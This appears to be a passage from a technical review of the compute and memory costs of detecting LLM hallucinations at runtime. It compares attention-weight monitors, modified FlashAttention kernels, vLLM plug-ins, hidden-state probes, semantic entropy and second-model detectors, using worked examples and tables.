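Suppose e^*s* is 1, 3, 4 and 2 for four tokens, and the kernel processes two tokens at a time. After the first block the sum is 4, so the second token seems to have a weight of 0.75. After the second block the sum is 10, and the second token's true weight is 0.30. The kernel only needs to keep a running sum and divide the mixture by it at the end, so it never stores the list of weights.

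### How much memory the weights take

Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. With 2,000 visible tokens, each decoding step produces 40 × 40 × 2,000 = 3.2 million attention weights, or 6.4 MB at two bytes each. Storing them for 200 steps takes about 1.3 GB for a single response. Immediately reducing each head's weights to one lookback ratio leaves 1,600 numbers per step, which take 3.2 KB, or 640 KB for all 200 steps.

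The prompt's attention weights are a bigger memory problem than the response's, because each of the prompt's 2,000 tokens has a row of weights in every head. Storing all of those rows would take 12.8 GB. The lookback ratio doesn't use them, so a fused kernel can process the prompt, and the monitor can start reading attention weights when the response begins.

At a single decoding step, 6.4 MB is small compared with the about 26 GB of parameters that Llama-2-13B reads to produce each token. Reading attention therefore probably slows decoding more by preventing use of the fast kernel and adding many small operations than by the amount of data involved.

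### What the slower kernel costs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed LEMON on Llama-2-13B as it answered one question from RAGTruth. They compared an ordinary decoding step with a monitored one, which had to use the eager kernel, add the new token to LEMON's graph and run the detector. Monitoring made each step 8% slower with the version of LEMON that mixes information across heads, and 6% slower with the simpler version. Of the 2.6 ms that the simpler version added per step, the detector took 0.3 ms, and reading attention and updating the graph took the rest.

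These percentages depend on how long a step takes without monitoring. If 2.6 ms is 6% of such a step, the step took roughly 43 ms. An optimised server could be much faster. Nvidia's A100 reads memory at about 1.9 TB per second, so it needs at least 13 ms to read the model's parameters. If a server came close to that limit and monitoring still added 2.6 ms, the slowdown would be about 20%.

The test also did not cover large batches or long prompts. A server usually generates text for many users at once and reads the parameters only once per step for all of them, but it computes attention separately for each user, so the monitor's work grows with the number of users. With 16 users, monitoring could add between 2.6 ms per step, if the GPU handles all the extra work in parallel, and 42 ms, if it handles none of it in parallel. Longer prompts also slow the eager kernel, and the prompts in RAGTruth's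 question-answering task are fairly short.

### A fused kernel that returns only sums

A monitor rarely needs the attention weights themselves. Volodichev and colleagues modified FlashAttention to compute the features of five published detectors without storing any attention maps. To compute the share of attention on the source, the kernel keeps a second running sum that includes only source tokens. If the first three tokens in the example above are the source, this sum is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the share is 8/10 = 0.8. The mean weight is then 0.8/3 = 0.27 per source token and 0.2 for the one generated token, which gives a lookback ratio of 0.57.

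Entropy needs one more running sum, because it can be rewritten as:

*H* = log(sum of e^*s*) − (average score, weighted by attention)

In the example, this is 2.30 − 1.02 = 1.28. Finding a token's attention to itself, the previous token or the opening marker takes only a quick lookup after the kernel finishes.

Sink scores are more expensive because they add up the attention that a token receives from many rows. Each row has its own total, which the kernel has only at the end of that row, so it has to compute all the scores a second time. The table shows how much time the extra work added to one attention layer, for texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of which the response made up 10% to 50%:

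| Features | Extra work | Added time per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the source, entropy, highest weight, self-attention, previous token, opening marker | Running sums and a few lookups | 1% to 30% |
| The same features, but with sink scores | Computing every score again | 16% to 87% |

Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the slowdown for the whole model is smaller. Extracting the features from every head of Qwen3-8B, including those for sink scores, added 16% to the time of one pass over 2,000 tokens and 1.4% over 35,000. The features took 22.5 KB per response token, which equals five four-byte numbers for each of the model's 1,152 heads. They were three to four orders of magnitude more accurate than features computed from stored attention maps, where each weight has been rounded to 16 bits.

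The modified kernel's advantage over storing attention maps was largest for long texts. For a 785-token response in a text of about 7,200 tokens, storing the maps added 501 ms and 2.1 GB of memory, while the modified kernel added 53 ms and 23 MB.

These measurements don't yet apply to live monitoring, because the kernel processes a finished response in one pass. Its Python code also takes 47 to 60 ms on the CPU each time it runs. That delay matters little in one pass over a long text, but repeating it at every decoding step would more than double the time per token in the LEMON test. Volodichev and colleagues expect that compiled code could remove most of this delay.

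A live version seems feasible. Each decoding step adds only one attention row per head, so fast kernels split the visible tokens among several processors and combine the results. Running sums are easy to combine. If one processor handles the first two tokens of the example and another handles the last two, their totals are 4 and 6, and their source totals are 4 and 4. Adding each pair gives 10 and 8, so the ratio is 8/10 as before. Volodichev and colleagues point out that their sums can be merged in this way, but they have not built the kernel.

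### Production servers

A monitor also has to work with the software that serves the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, does not provide access to attention weights or hidden states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) describes a plug-in that adds this access. The operator lists the attention heads to monitor, and the plug-in saves their queries and keys, the vectors from which a model computes its attention scores. A separate program then uses them to reconstruct the attention weights. The paper reports a "small decoding overhead" but gives no figure, and it advises developers to capture as few internal states as possible.

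Saving queries takes less memory than saving attention weights. In Llama-2-13B, each head's query has 128 numbers, so the queries for one step take 0.4 MB, compared with 6.4 MB for the attention weights over 2,000 tokens. The keys are already in the server's memory because the model needs them at every step. However, the monitor has to repeat part of the attention calculation.

The plug-in rebuilds attention after the model finishes, which suits checks on prompts and completed responses. Stopping a response midway is harder because of CUDA graphs, which are recordings of GPU operations. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that vLLM typically records these operations at startup and replays them at each step instead of running the original code. A monitor added to that code after the recording would have no effect.

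Operations inside a CUDA graph also may not make the CPU and GPU wait for each other (*RoCoKV*, 2026). A detector that runs on the CPU and must check each token before decoding continues would break this rule. The detector could instead run on the GPU as part of the graph, which should be easy for a logistic regression. Alternatively, the CPU could check the scores slightly late and stop the response a token or two after the alarm.

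*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system for live speech translation, captures attention data inside these recordings. It installs an observer before vLLM makes the recording. At each step, the observer copies the queries and keys of selected heads into fixed-size buffers, and a short program then rebuilds only the part of the attention map that the system needs. vLLM's compiler would normally delete the observer because nothing in the model depends on it, so the observer returns a zero that the model adds to its attention output.

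Large models are harder to check because servers often split their attention heads among several GPUs. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) captured queries and keys from a 35-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Each GPU saved the data for its own heads, and the two halves were joined afterwards. A logistic regression running during generation wouldn't need to move all this data. Each GPU could multiply its own heads' features by their coefficients, add the results, and send a single number to be added to those from the other GPUs.

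### Models with few full-attention layers

Many recent models use full attention in only some of their layers, which leaves less data to read. Qwen3.5-9B has 128 full-attention heads, so 2,000 visible tokens produce 256,000 attention weights per step, or about 0.5 MB. If all 32 layers used full attention, there would be four times as much. The detector that Hu and colleagues retrained for this model still worked well.

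The remaining layers may not help a monitor much. Linear-attention layers compress earlier text into a running summary and have no row of attention weights to read. Other models, such as gpt-oss, have layers that attend only to a short stretch of recent text. Once the source document is outside that stretch, its share of attention in those layers is zero. Volodichev and colleagues' kernel does not support such layers.

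The variety of designs also makes it hard to write one monitor for all models. In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers changed the full-attention layers of six models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. vLLM had no setting for this, so they wrote a plug-in and their own kernels. The standard kernels also differed, because the kernel for Qwen3.5 could not handle the head sizes and attention sinks of Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. Anyone writing an attention monitor would have the same problem.

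### Computing features and running the detector

A simple detector adds almost no computation once the features are available. Logistic regression on Llama-2-13B needs 1,600 multiplications per check, while the model performs roughly 13 billion for each token. HALMES is larger, but its first layer has 1.5 million weights, about 0.02% as many as the model it monitors.

Graph detectors need more memory because they keep individual attention weights. In CHARM, each link between two tokens carries one weight for each of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads, or about 4 KB at four bytes each. Frasca and colleagues measured CHARM's average memory use on question answering at different cut-offs for small attention weights:

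| Cut-off | Average number of links | GPU memory | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 1,177 MB | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 363 MB | 40.3% |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 104 MB | 40.3% |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 60 MB | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 23 MB | 38.4% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.05 reduced memory by 91% without lowering AUPR. The strictest cut-off lowered AUPR by only about two points. But this saves memory only in the detector. The software still has to read all the weights to decide which ones to keep.

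CHARM took about 1 ms to score a response, not counting the time to extract the attention. Because new tokens never change earlier scores in CHARM or LEMON, the software can score each token as it is generated without reprocessing the whole graph. The work for each token then grows only in proportion to the length of the text so far.

### Checking less often or reading fewer heads

Running the detector less often saves little time. If LEMON's detector ran every eight tokens instead of every token, its average time would fall from 0.3 ms to about 0.04 ms per token. The other 2.3 ms would remain, because the monitor would still have to read attention and update the graph at every token to describe the whole window.

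Reading attention less often saves much more time. In *COMPASS* (2025), a detector takes an extra reading only every few tokens, and the system rescales certain attention heads if the risk of hallucination is high. If LEMON did all its added work at one step in eight, that work would average 0.3 ms per token, less than 1% of the step time in that test.

Skipping readings makes the signal noisier. If the noise in each reading were independent, averaging eight readings would reduce it to 35% of its original size, while averaging two would reduce it only to 71%. But attention at neighbouring tokens is probably similar, so skipping readings loses less information than this calculation suggests.

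Checking every eight tokens also delays the alarm by up to seven tokens, or 3.5 on average, which matters because hallucinated spans are often short. But fewer checks mean fewer chances of a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to check every few tokens and also at names and numbers, where errors do the most harm.

The benefit of reading fewer heads depends on the software. A detector with 100 heads needs only 0.4 MB of weights per step over 2,000 tokens, and Chuang and colleagues found that it loses little accuracy. But the eager kernel produces the weights for a whole layer at once, so the saving depends on how many layers those heads occupy. Ko and colleagues, for example, describe a detector of malicious prompts that uses 41 heads spread over 13 layers. Choosing a few neighbouring layers is therefore better with an eager kernel, while choosing individual heads works well with a plug-in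 that captures queries and keys. If the kernel returns only sums, there is little reason to leave out any heads, because 1,600 ratios take just 3.2 KB.

### Repair costs more than detection

Detection adds a few percent to each step in the LEMON test, but repair can multiply the model's computation. When Chuang and colleagues choose among eight continuations of eight tokens each, the model generates 64 tokens and discards 56 of them. A 200-token response therefore requires generating about 1,600 tokens, regardless of the length of the continuations. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling takes a non-negligible amount of time, unlike the classifier.

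A GPU can generate the eight continuations in parallel, so the response won't necessarily take eight times as long. On a busy server, though, the extra continuations take up capacity that could serve other users. Sampling the seven alternatives only when the monitor flags a continuation would take much less computation. If it flagged 20% of continuations, the model would generate 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4 tokens for each one kept.

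| Intervention | Approximate extra work for the model |
|---|---|
| Stopping the response | None, and it saves the work of writing the rest |
| Deleting an invented object | Rewriting from the deleted word onwards |
| Contrastive decoding at 70% of steps | 0.7 extra passes per token |
| Hiding image patches | One or two more complete descriptions for each flagged one |
| Always choosing among eight continuations | Seven extra tokens for each one kept |

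With a threshold that withholds 10% of the text, LEMON would save roughly 10% of the decoding steps by stopping generation, which may more than offset the 6% to 8% overhead it adds to each step.

Contrastive decoding at every step needs about two passes per token, one normal and one impaired. Using it at 70% of steps should need only about 1.7 passes per token, so HALMES could in theory be 15% faster than using it at every step. But when Hu and colleagues timed both on the same hardware with 100 samples, HALMES was slightly slower.

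Hu and colleagues attribute the small slowdown to the detector and consider it acceptable. But the slowdown also means that skipping passes did not produce the expected time saving. Reading the attention may have taken as much time as the skipped passes saved. The software may also have kept the impaired run going in the background, since that run needs to process every new token before it can be used again. They compared HALMES only with constant contrastive decoding, so they did not measure how much slower it is than ordinary generation.

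### Running costs of other detectors

Hidden-state probes require the least extra computation of the alternatives. The model already computes its hidden states, and they remain available when it uses fused attention kernels. One layer of Llama-2-13B produces 5,120 numbers per token, or about 10 KB. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports probe times of 1.3 to 6.7 ms, compared with 4.33 seconds to generate the answer. The reported totals imply that the probe ran once per answer. Running the slowest probe after each of 100 tokens would take 0.67 seconds, adding about 15% to the generation time, so the choice of probe matters for live use.

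Repeated sampling is much slower. Frasca and colleagues found that semantic entropy took an average of 5.9 seconds per film question, even though the model generated the ten extra answers in parallel. Grouping the answers by meaning took 1.35 seconds of that. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared several kinds of detector on a consumer GPU. The full experiment took four to eight hours, most of it spent on the two methods that needed several answers to each prompt.

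The computation a second model adds depends mainly on its size, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A second model with 0.6 billion parameters adds about 5% to the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model, while one with 8 billion adds about 60%. The second model only has to process the source and the response, which is faster than generating text because it can process many tokens at once. Volodichev and colleagues' smallest second model took less than 100 ms to process 2,000 tokens and extract the attention features.

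| Method | Measured cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 6% to 8% more time per decoding step | Llama-2-13B, one sample |
| Modified fused kernel | 1.4% to 16% more time for one pass | Qwen3-8B, finished responses |
| Hidden-state probe | 1.3 to 6.7 ms per answer | Answers that took 4.33 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | 5.9 seconds per answer | Film questions, ten extra answers |
| Second model with 0.6 billion parameters | Under 100 ms per response | Texts of 2,000 tokens |

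A second model lets the main server keep its fast kernels and recordings unchanged. It can also follow a response as it is generated, reading each new token once, although Volodichev and colleagues tested only finished responses. Operators who already run vLLM will usually find a hidden-state probe or a small second model easier to deploy than an attention monitor.

An operator who prefers attention-based monitoring should time the monitor on their own server with a realistic number of simultaneous users. Timing it first with only the attention reading, then adding the features, the detector and the intervention in turn, would show which part needs to be faster. The most useful measure is the total number of tokens the server delivers per second, because a delay that one user hardly notices can still reduce the number of users the server can handle.
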